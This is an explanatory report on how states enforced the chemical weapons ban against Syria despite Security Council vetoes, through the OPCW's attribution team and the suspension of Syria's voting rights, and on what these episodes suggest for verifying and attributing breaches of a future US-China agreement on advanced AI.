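# Enforcing AI agreements when a great power can veto action: lessons from the response to Syria's chemical weapons

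## The chemical weapons treaty, the veto and AI agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Almost every state belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Its inspectors check that members destroy their stocks, and its member states decide together what to do about a member that breaks the rules. The OPCW cannot force a state to comply. The United Nations Security Council can impose binding sanctions and authorize the use of force, but any one of five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block such a decision alone, a power called the veto.

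During Syria's civil war, the government kept using chemical weapons after it joined the CWC. Russia's veto prevented the Security Council from punishing it, and other states turned to measures that needed no Security Council vote. Any future agreement on advanced AI would face the same difficulty, because the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, both hold the veto and could use it to protect a violator or themselves. Syria was the easier case because it was a weak state with a powerful ally, whereas a serious breach of an AI agreement might well come from a powerful state itself.

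### The ban and the OPCW

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the CWC extended the ban to all circumstances and allowed no state to opt out of any part of it. Serbin (2025), in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition*, argues that the ban on use is also customary law, meaning a rule that binds every state because states generally follow it and regard it as a legal duty. On that view, the ban binds even North Korea, which is outside the CWC along with Egypt, Israel and South Sudan. Most of the OPCW's procedures, however, work only against members. Despite this broad legal base, Serbin finds enforcement inconsistent, and points to recent chemical weapons use in Ukraine, Syria, Sudan, the United Kingdom and Malaysia.

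The Conference of the States Parties, one of the OPCW's three bodies, is the assembly of all members. It meets every year, and each state has one vote and no veto. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should settle matters of substance by consensus if they can. If they cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring them to agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass the decision. Abstentions do not count, so opponents need more than a third of the votes cast to block it.

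The OPCW Executive Council is smaller, and a coalition trying to act will find it harder to win a vote there. The Conference elects its 41 members for two-year terms by region: ten seats for Western and other states, nine each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. For sixteen of these seats, the treaty favours the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Industrial weight therefore helps a state get a seat, but every member has one vote. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote, and fourteen states can block a proposal just by abstaining. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes consensus as the usual practice, so a contested vote is already a sign of unusual disagreement.

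The last of the three, the Technical Secretariat, employs the inspectors. It establishes facts, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. The member states decide how to respond to its findings.

### From a question to a referral

The Chemical Weapons Convention's response to a suspected violation starts mildly. Under Article IX, any member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other state must answer within ten days. The doubting state can also send its question through the OPCW Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass it on. If the answer is inadequate, the doubting state can ask for more, and the Council may call for a group of experts to examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members.

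Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW Executive Council, 31 of its 41 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It may shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it has to let the team in. On paper, this is among the strongest inspection rights states have granted one another, but no member used it in the treaty's first quarter-century.

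If the OPCW Executive Council finds a compliance problem, it consults the state concerned and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If the state misses that date, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference, on the Council's recommendation, to restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty until it complies. The Conference cannot expel the state, because Article VIII forbids depriving a member of its membership. The drafters had good reason for this rule, since a state outside the treaty would have no obligation to cooperate with inspectors.

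Article XII provides two further measures, neither of which depends on a missed deadline. If banned activities may do "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the treaty, the Conference can recommend collective measures to its members, such as limits on trade. Members can ignore a recommendation, and the measures must conform to international law, which rules out military force in all but a few circumstances. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference must bring the matter to the attention of the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW Executive Council can do the same directly if the case is also urgent.

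| Step | Who decides | What it takes | Security Council vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member | Nothing further | No |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | Fewer than 31 of 41 on the OPCW Executive Council voting to stop it | No |
| Request to put things right | OPCW Executive Council | 28 of 41 | No |
| Restriction or suspension of rights | Conference, on the OPCW Executive Council's recommendation | Two-thirds of votes cast | No |
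| Recommended collective measures | Conference | Two-thirds of votes cast | No |
| Referral to the General Assembly and Security Council | Conference or OPCW Executive Council | Two-thirds of votes cast, or 28 of 41 | No |
| Binding sanctions or authority to use force | Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes |

A large enough group of states can therefore take every step inside the treaty, even if any of the five veto holders object. They can even refer a case to the United Nations without anyone's permission there, since a referral only passes on the case file. The veto matters when someone wants to require unwilling states to act, or to use force.

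### Chapter VII and the veto

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council its coercive powers. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise military action. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, gives the sanctions on North Korea and the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 war as examples. In Iraq, the Council set up its own commission to supervise the destruction of chemical and biological weapons, and the inspectors discovered weapons work that nobody outside Iraq had known about. The inspectors had strong powers, and no permanent member obstructed them at the start.

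The General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote and none has a veto, can only make recommendations. A substantive Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting no, though not by abstaining. The Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is voting on peaceful settlement. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of a violation may veto its own punishment. The same course chapter calls it "highly unlikely" that the Council would now authorise force even after a nuclear, biological or chemical attack.

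### Syria, 2012 to 2025

Reports of chemical attacks in Syria began in 2012. Syria had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW had no authority over it. The UN instead used a procedure that lets any member state ask the Secretary-General to have an alleged attack investigated. The investigators confirmed four attacks, but their task did not include naming the attacker. By far the worst attack came on 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs outside Damascus.

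The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks it had agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Under pressure from both countries, Syria joined the CWC. The Security Council unanimously backed the plan in Resolution 2118, which provided for Chapter VII measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. But imposing those measures would require another vote, which any permanent member could veto.

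The disarmament went quickly for a country at war. The OPCW and the UN ran a joint mission, and by 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction or conversion of all the stocks and production sites that Syria had declared. But from 2014 a team of OPCW specialists worked through gaps and contradictions in Syria's declarations, and at the end of 2024 it was still reporting that they were incomplete and inaccurate.

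The attacks also continued. A fact-finding mission that the OPCW set up in 2014 had looked into 74 alleged attacks by March 2025 and confirmed 20, according to *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*. The mission established only whether an attack had taken place. Other investigators handled attribution, the official finding of who carried out an attack, first under a Security Council mandate that a Russian veto ended in 2017, and then inside the OPCW. They held the Syrian government responsible for most of the attacks they could attribute and the Islamic State group for the rest. OPCW members later suspended some of Syria's rights and recommended limits on trade in chemicals with it.

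In December 2024 a rebel offensive overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The interim government announced in 2025 that it would eliminate what remained of the chemical weapons programme and cooperate with the OPCW. Syria's policy changed when its government fell in a war, so it is hard to say how much the outside measures achieved, and any later success would not by itself show that they had worked.

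### AI agreements in December 2026

AI has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and on AI they agreed mostly to hold talks.

As their September summit in Washington closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported two on AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets beside the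 American text. In both versions, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views".

The incident channel is the closest thing to a CWC provision, since either government could use it to ask the kind of question that Article IX allows. But Article IX obliges the other side to answer within ten days. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November. They also planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models.

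A week later the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Thorbecke observed in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's official account had one line on the subject. The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". The agreement Bessent described covers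 how armies use AI and doesn't limit how powerful a system anyone may build.

The United States and China had little trust in each other in any case. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips, the specialised processors needed in large numbers to train and run advanced AI. Thorbecke doubts that a top-down accord is the most likely route to progress, and has more hope in researchers and companies in both countries, who could share information about risks out of self-interest, without a treaty. That might well make AI safer, but there would be nothing to enforce, because a company that stopped sharing would not be breaking an agreement between states.

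The wider forums have not filled the gap. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two new UN bodies for civilian AI: a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports will not prescribe policy. The dialogue is for discussion, and the United States rejected it and stayed away from its launch. Much of China's proposal for a world organisation for AI cooperation is about helping other countries build their own capabilities. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, but it is the law of one bloc. The code of practice that spells out those duties is voluntary, and by January 2026 no Chinese company had signed it.

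None of these arrangements commits the United States or China to a binding limit on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The closest text to a CWC for AI is a model agreement against premature superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. No government has adopted this proposal, called the MIRI draft below.

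## Naming the attacker after Russia's vetoes

Resolution 2118, which the Security Council adopted on 27 September 2013, gave Syria binding duties but set no penalty for breaking them. Syria had to give up its chemical weapons and let inspectors visit any site and question anyone they thought important. Paragraph 21 promises Chapter VII measures, but the resolution does not list the measures or set a procedure for deciding that Syria had failed to comply (full text in UN Press, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*, 2013). It left both to a further vote, which Russia could veto.

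The two governments behind the plan described it differently on the night of the vote. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, told the other members that the Council "will impose measures" if Syria did not comply. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic use of coercion. He added that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". Both speeches are in the meeting's verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Lavrov was right about the procedure, and the resolution's vagueness about enforcement probably helped to make the vote unanimous. His standard of proof also mattered, because investigators in a war zone can hardly ever reach certainty, and a veto holder judges for itself whether they have.

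### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

By early 2015 the OPCW's fact-finding mission had established "with a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three Syrian villages the year before, but it could not say who. On 7 August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, voted in favour and said the JIM would help answer the question of who had used the weapons. But the JIM's mandate lasted only one year, and the Council alone could extend it. That clause of Resolution 2235, reproduced in UN Press' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), attracted little notice at the time.

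The JIM had a three-member leadership panel and 23 staff in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to its fact sheet, *OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018). It picked nine cases from 2014 and 2015, which United Nations (2016) lists by place and date. By the end of 2016 it had attributed the attacks on Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas to the Syrian armed forces and one on Marea to the Islamic State group. It had not attributed the other five cases.

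Britain, France and the United States then asked the Security Council to keep the promise it had made in 2013. Their draft resolution named 21 people and organisations linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including the commander of a helicopter brigade. *A Veto to Ponder* (DeBartolo, 2017) explains that every UN member would have had to freeze the assets of those named and refuse them entry. The draft also banned sales of helicopters to the Syrian government. On 28 February 2017 it received nine votes, the minimum for adoption, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against it, and three members abstained (UN News, *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons*, 2017). Russia's stated reason was a lack of proof (DW, *Russia vetoes UN sanctions on Syria*, 2017).

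Doubts about the evidence went beyond Syria's allies. Ethiopia abstained because the JIM had used a low standard, "sufficient information to reach a conclusion". DeBartolo, a US State Department official then on leave, accepted that this would not be enough for a criminal conviction, but argued that sanctions meant to hinder further attacks need only reasonable grounds. That seems right, since governments can lift an asset freeze if the evidence changes. But the Council had not agreed on a standard before the JIM started naming people, so each member could apply its own.

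### The end of the JIM

The Council had renewed the JIM once, in November 2016, and the JIM's second year was due to end on 17 November 2017. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed around 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the attack, and the JIM began investigating the attack.

On 24 October, two days before the JIM's findings were due, the United States asked the Council to extend its mandate for another year. Vassily Nebenzia, who had succeeded Churkin, objected that the Council should read the findings first, and proposed adjourning until 7 November. He lost that vote and vetoed the extension, which had eleven votes in favour. His request was not unreasonable, because the mandate still had more than three weeks to run, but the other side had a reason to hurry. The 2016 renewal had come late, many experienced investigators had left, and the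 JIM had been unable to work for six months, according to Uruguay's ambassador in UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

On 26 October, the JIM held the Syrian government responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for a 2016 attack on Umm Hawsh with sulfur mustard (a blistering agent). Its head, Edmond Mulet, told the Council that his team had examined eight scenarios for Khan Shaykhun, including one in which someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government. He acknowledged that the team could place Syrian aircraft close to the town at the time of the bombing, but could not establish with certainty which type of plane had dropped the bomb or whether it had come from the Shayrat airbase (UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017)).

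The United States tried again on 16 November with a draft it had revised three times. The argument was now about the JIM's methods, because it had not gone to Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase. China abstained, citing the lack of site visits among its reasons, and Bolivia voted against. Matthew Rycroft, the British ambassador, answered that investigators would have run an unacceptable risk of attack in the town, and that the JIM had already explained why samples from the base would not help. He had a good case on the samples, because a negative result half a year after the attack would not have cleared the air force. He also asked why the account of a government accused of war crimes should outweigh laboratory results and victims' testimony. *The situation in the Middle East* (UN Security Council, 2017) contains his speech and the others.

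Eleven members again voted in favour, and Russia again vetoed the draft. A rival text by Russia and China, which would have sent the investigators to the scenes of attacks, got four votes, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The next day Japan proposed extending the JIM for just 30 days, to leave time for a compromise. Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017) reports that this proposal got twelve votes, more than either US draft. Russia vetoed it too, and the JIM closed the same day, with about 60 alleged attacks still under examination at the OPCW. Nebenzia had asked for more time in October, so his refusal of 30 days in November is hard to reconcile with a wish for a better investigation.

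The one-year mandate made it easy for Russia to end the JIM, because Russia had to agree to renew it every year. If the Council had set it up with no end date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

### The vote in The Hague

In April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, Russia vetoed a US proposal for a new investigative body. Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW instead, where no state has a veto, and called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. On 27 June, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed 71 of the 106 votes cast.

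Russia and other opponents argued that the Conference had no right to give the OPCW the power to assign blame. In their view, the CWC lets the OPCW establish whether someone has used chemical weapons, but assigning blame is a matter for the Security Council, so adding that power meant amending the treaty. A single no vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, so if Russia was right, it could block the change.

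The supporters relied on Article VIII of the CWC, under which the Conference oversees the treaty, reviews compliance and acts to promote the treaty's object and purpose. The article also requires the Conference to take "the necessary measures" to remedy a violation. The supporters could add that the new investigators would only establish facts, leaving members to decide whether there had been a breach. The objection had some basis in the text, since the CWC does not mention naming perpetrators. But the supporters had the better argument, because the Conference can hardly remedy a violation or suspend the violator if nobody may identify who committed it.

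### How the OPCW's investigators work

The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019. It investigates cases where the fact-finding mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and where the JIM never issued a report. It chooses among them by the severity of the attack, the amount and reliability of the available information, and the chemical involved. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard, which is lower than a criminal court's. The IIT cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and for more than five years the Syrian government refused to let it into the country.

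The IIT's fifth report, which OPCW (2026) published in January, shows how the team works from a distance. It covers an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The IIT reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, some of them from spotters who had watched for aircraft. It also had the gas cylinder from the scene, which the fact-finding mission had received in April 2017 and kept on OPCW premises. Laboratories tested the cylinder's rust, paint and brass valve for signs of chlorine. Outside specialists new to the case simulated over 40,000 trajectories to work out how the cylinder could have ended up where it did.

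The IIT tested this evidence against four explanations:

- Someone released a chemical at the site and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack, so the victims' symptoms were real.
- Nobody used a chemical. Someone planted an empty cylinder, and people acted out the symptoms for the camera.
- An aircraft delivered the chemical.
- Someone launched or spread it in some other way.

The IIT concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder near a hospital built into caves. The chlorine injured 35 people whom the IIT could name and affected dozens more. The helicopter had flown from the Hama airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, a government unit. The IIT identified the unit's commander, but the OPCW blacked out his name in the public version.

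The IIT has now attributed seven attacks in five reports:

| Report | Attack | Weapon | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State group |
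| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

After the IIT's first report, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. The IIT also passes its material to a UN evidence repository for use in later trials. It is less clear that naming culprits deterred anyone. Sweden's ambassador had said the JIM had an important deterrent effect, but the attacks on Kafr Zeita, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun all took place while the JIM existed.

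### Disputes over the evidence

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons and suggested that its enemies had staged the attacks. It also argued that gassing an open valley at Kafr Zeita would have made no military sense. Two of the four explanations the IIT considered involved staging, and it asked Syria for evidence to support its claims but received nothing concrete. The military argument is also weak, because the attack came during an offensive to stop rebels from reaching the city of Hama.

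The complaint that investigators had not visited the scene is stronger, because distance limits what they can establish. But Resolution 2118 required Syria to give them access, and in OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) the Conference recorded that Syria had failed to give the IIT any. Rejecting findings on that ground would give accused governments a reason to refuse entry.

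After Assad's fall, the new authorities opened the country, and in September 2025 they gave the IIT official documents on the Kafr Zeita attack. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation. The documents are a useful check on the team's work from outside Syria, though they came from people who had fought Assad and had reason to want him blamed. Security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita, and it judged that a visit nine years after the attack would have added little. In a correction two months after the report, OPCW (2026) added a note to its table of the cylinder's markings, cautioning that industrial gas cylinders are made to be used many times. A marking may therefore be weak evidence of who last filled a cylinder.

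Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria added sites, materials and munitions to its original declaration in June 2026, confirming the inspectors' old suspicion that the declaration was incomplete. The additions show that Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, but they don't prove who dropped any particular cylinder.

### Attributing a breach of an AI agreement

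States negotiating an AI agreement could write an attribution team into the treaty, with its own budget and no end date. Nobody could then end the team's work by blocking its renewal, as Russia did with the JIM, or argue, as Russia did about the IIT, that members had invented a power the treaty never gave them. The treaty could also set the standard of proof before anyone knows who will be accused first. Once there is a suspect, governments will tend to prefer whichever standard suits them, and Lavrov's "100 per cent" is much stricter than "reasonable grounds".

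However, such a treaty would be harder to conclude. Syria joined the CWC almost five years before the OPCW had any power to name perpetrators. The United States and China, by contrast, would know from the draft that the team might one day investigate them. They might refuse to sign, or insist that the team act only with their consent, which would in effect give each of them a veto.

Such a team would have several kinds of evidence to work with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. It suggests starting with the AI chips. Few companies can make them, so inspectors could follow them from the factory, count them in data centres and install cameras to see that none leave. Each data centre would also keep a register of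 what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They would then subtract the work they could account for from the most the chips could have done. For example, ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, at most 300,000 are left for hidden work, and inspectors would have to work out whether a forbidden run could fit into that.

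Power use is weaker evidence. High power use shows that a data centre is busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell from it what the chips are computing if a well-resourced state is trying to mislead them. They have more confidence in interviews and whistleblowers, which have a long record in arms control. Witnesses were central in Syria too, but many had themselves been attacked, in towns the government did not control. Witnesses to a secret training run would mostly work for the accused company or government and live within its reach, and few would talk without strong protection.

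The largest difference is what investigators know at the start. In Kafr Zeita, people had fallen ill at a known place and time, and a cylinder lay on the ground. The fact-finding mission could establish that a chemical attack had happened, and the hard part was showing who had carried it out. A hidden training run leaves no casualties or crater. The chips it uses can also do lawful work, and the only breach may be the total amount of computing. A state could spread the run over several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that no single site was in breach or looked suspicious. For AI, the hard part would be showing that a breach had happened at all. Naming the culprit might then be easier, since data centres have owners, unless the culprit had rented the chips through a company in another country.

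Timing also matters more for AI than for chemical weapons. A laboratory can find traces of a nerve agent in soil that nobody had tested before, but a count of chips means little without an earlier count to compare it with. An owner can also delete or rewrite the records of past computations before inspectors arrive. An AI attribution team that started work after the first accusation, as the IIT did, might find nothing left to examine, so it would need to collect records from the day the treaty took effect.

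Scher and Thiergart expected most technical methods to need years of development, but thought physical inspections could begin at once. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors inside data centres in the United States and China. They would need the kind of access that Syria denied the IIT until the Assad government fell.

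## Suspending Syria's votes at the treaty body

The IIT's first report, on the attacks on Ltamenah, reached OPCW members in April 2020. It gave them an official finding against the Syrian government that they could act on without the Security Council. Just over a year later, they used it to suspend Syria's voting rights, a penalty the OPCW has imposed on no other member.

### The 90-day deadline

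Before the Conference could suspend Syria, the OPCW Executive Council had to set it a deadline. On 9 July 2020 the OPCW Executive Council adopted decision EC-94/DEC.2, which France had proposed on behalf of 40 states. The decision gave Syria 90 days to complete three measures:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons for the Ltamenah attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still held, including sarin, the ingredients of sarin and any chlorine not meant for lawful uses, along with its production sites;
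- resolve every outstanding issue with its original declaration.

These demands rested on the inference that if Syria's air force was still dropping sarin in 2017, by which time Syria was supposed to have given up its whole arsenal, it must have had stocks or production sites that it had never declared. The inference is strong for sarin, which has no civilian use, but weaker for chlorine, which any country may keep for treating water. France's ambassador argued that, besides using the weapons, Syria had broken the treaty by submitting an incomplete declaration and by refusing the IIT visas and information (Vassy, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Luis Vassy*, 2021).

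The vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained.

Syria missed the deadline, and on 14 October 2020 the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had declared nothing new and had not resolved the outstanding issues. Unlike Resolution 2118, EC-94/DEC.2 provided for an automatic next step if the Director-General reported failure. The Executive Council would then recommend that the Conference take action under Article XII at its next session. France and its partners therefore did not have to win a second contested vote among the Council's 41 members.

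### What Syria lost and what it kept

The Conference took up the matter in April 2021, a few days after the IIT published its second report, which covered the attack on Saraqib. France now had the support of 46 states. Talks failed to produce a text that everyone could accept, and on 21 April the Conference adopted decision C-25/DEC.9 by vote.

| Right or duty | After 21 April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Voting in the Conference and the OPCW Executive Council | Suspended |
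| Standing for election to the OPCW Executive Council | Suspended |
| Holding office in either body or its subsidiary organs | Suspended |
| Membership of the treaty | Kept |
| Attending meetings, speaking and submitting documents | Kept |
| Declaring and destroying chemical weapons, admitting inspectors, never using the weapons | Still binding |

Vassy told the other members that the proposal was not meant to exclude Syria from the OPCW's organs. Britain's ambassador, Joanna Roper, called the decision "a measured response" (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

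The penalty was mild. Syria lost one vote out of 193 in the Conference, where it had been on the losing side anyway. The ban on standing for election had more practical value, because it kept Syria off the OPCW Executive Council. A single hostile member can affect the outcome there, as the narrow vote of July 2020 had shown.

### How the vote worked

Eighty-seven states voted for the suspension, 15 voted against it and 34 abstained. Syria, Russia and China were among the 15. Without the abstentions, that made 102 votes, of which the required two-thirds was 68. Other counting rules would have produced a different result:

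| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 87 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast (the actual rule) | 68 of 102 | Passes with 19 to spare |
| Two-thirds of votes and abstentions together | 91 of 136 | Fails by 4 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 of 193 | Fails by 42 |
| Any one of the five veto holders can block | No Russian or Chinese no vote | Fails |

Russia's vote counted the same as any other state's. With 87 states in favor, opponents needed 44 no votes to defeat the decision. Russia would have had to persuade 29 of the 34 abstainers to vote no, or 20 supporters to change sides. No state could do either alone, and the abstainers could avoid taking sides without blocking the majority.

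The rule also allowed states making up only 45 per cent of the membership to pass the suspension. Quinn and Masterson report that many of the states that voted no complained that the OPCW had become politicised or doubted the IIT's legitimacy, and that some objected to the voting procedure. Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, said the Western states' real aim was regime change. The 45 per cent share is a weak ground for complaint, because every member had accepted the voting rule by joining the treaty, and 57 of them neither voted nor recorded an abstention. If the treaty had required two-thirds of the whole membership, their absence would have helped Syria.

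### Restoring Syria's rights

Under C-25/DEC.9, the Conference would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General had reported that all three measures from July 2020 were complete. Assad's government did not complete any of them.

When the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's obligations stayed the same, because a treaty binds the state whoever governs it. The new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates in February 2025, including the IIT's, and inspectors began visiting sites the following month. But completing the measures was going to take a long time, even with a willing government. Besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited just over 20, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*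 (2026). Threats in the region had made them leave the country in March, and work on the ground stopped for weeks. The documents the government had handed over also had to be read, and they ran to more than 60,000 pages, according to its UN ambassador in the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

OPCW members therefore changed the conditions. In October 2025 the OPCW Executive Council adopted a proposal by Qatar for faster destruction of any remnants, and in the same decision encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference adopted a one-page decision, C-30/DEC.8, authorising the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", without specifying how much progress would be enough. The Conference also declared that the decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of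 the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

The OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, in decision EC-112/DEC.7, six years after it set the 90-day deadline. Qatar drafted the text and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The OPCW attributed the decision to a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, and cited Syria's amended declaration and its help with inspections (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

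Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration were still open, according to Abdulghany. There were also 19 open issues in 2020, when the OPCW Executive Council told Syria to resolve them, though the two lists may not match item for item. The count is a poor measure of what had changed in those six years, because inspectors could now get into the sites.

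### The weapons found in 2026

In early May 2026 an OPCW team visited several undeclared sites near Syria's northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and separately some chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. The bombs were the type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026).

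The find supports the inference behind EC-94/DEC.2. In 2020 the OPCW concluded from the use of sarin bombs that Syria must have concealed part of its programme. Six years later, its inspectors saw bombs of that type at sites that Assad's government had never declared. The matching type doesn't prove that these bombs came from the same production run or store as those dropped on Ltamenah.

On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a previously undeclared chemical for making nerve agents, and empty munitions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria had also declared two storage facilities, which held the new finds (The Algemeiner, *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). On the day it restored Syria's rights, the OPCW Executive Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction of munitions at Al-Qutayfah,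 north of Damascus, and inspection arrangements for the stores there and in Homs.

In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed in Syria since 2014. The bombs fell under the treaty's Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons. Destroying them therefore removed less immediate danger than the number might suggest, although someone could have filled them later.

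The search continues, and the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that in early November inspectors had identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). She also said she aimed to make Syria a normal case within the OPCW. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate that the remaining work will need an additional 12.3 million euros for 2027 alone.

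### A reward or a lowered bar

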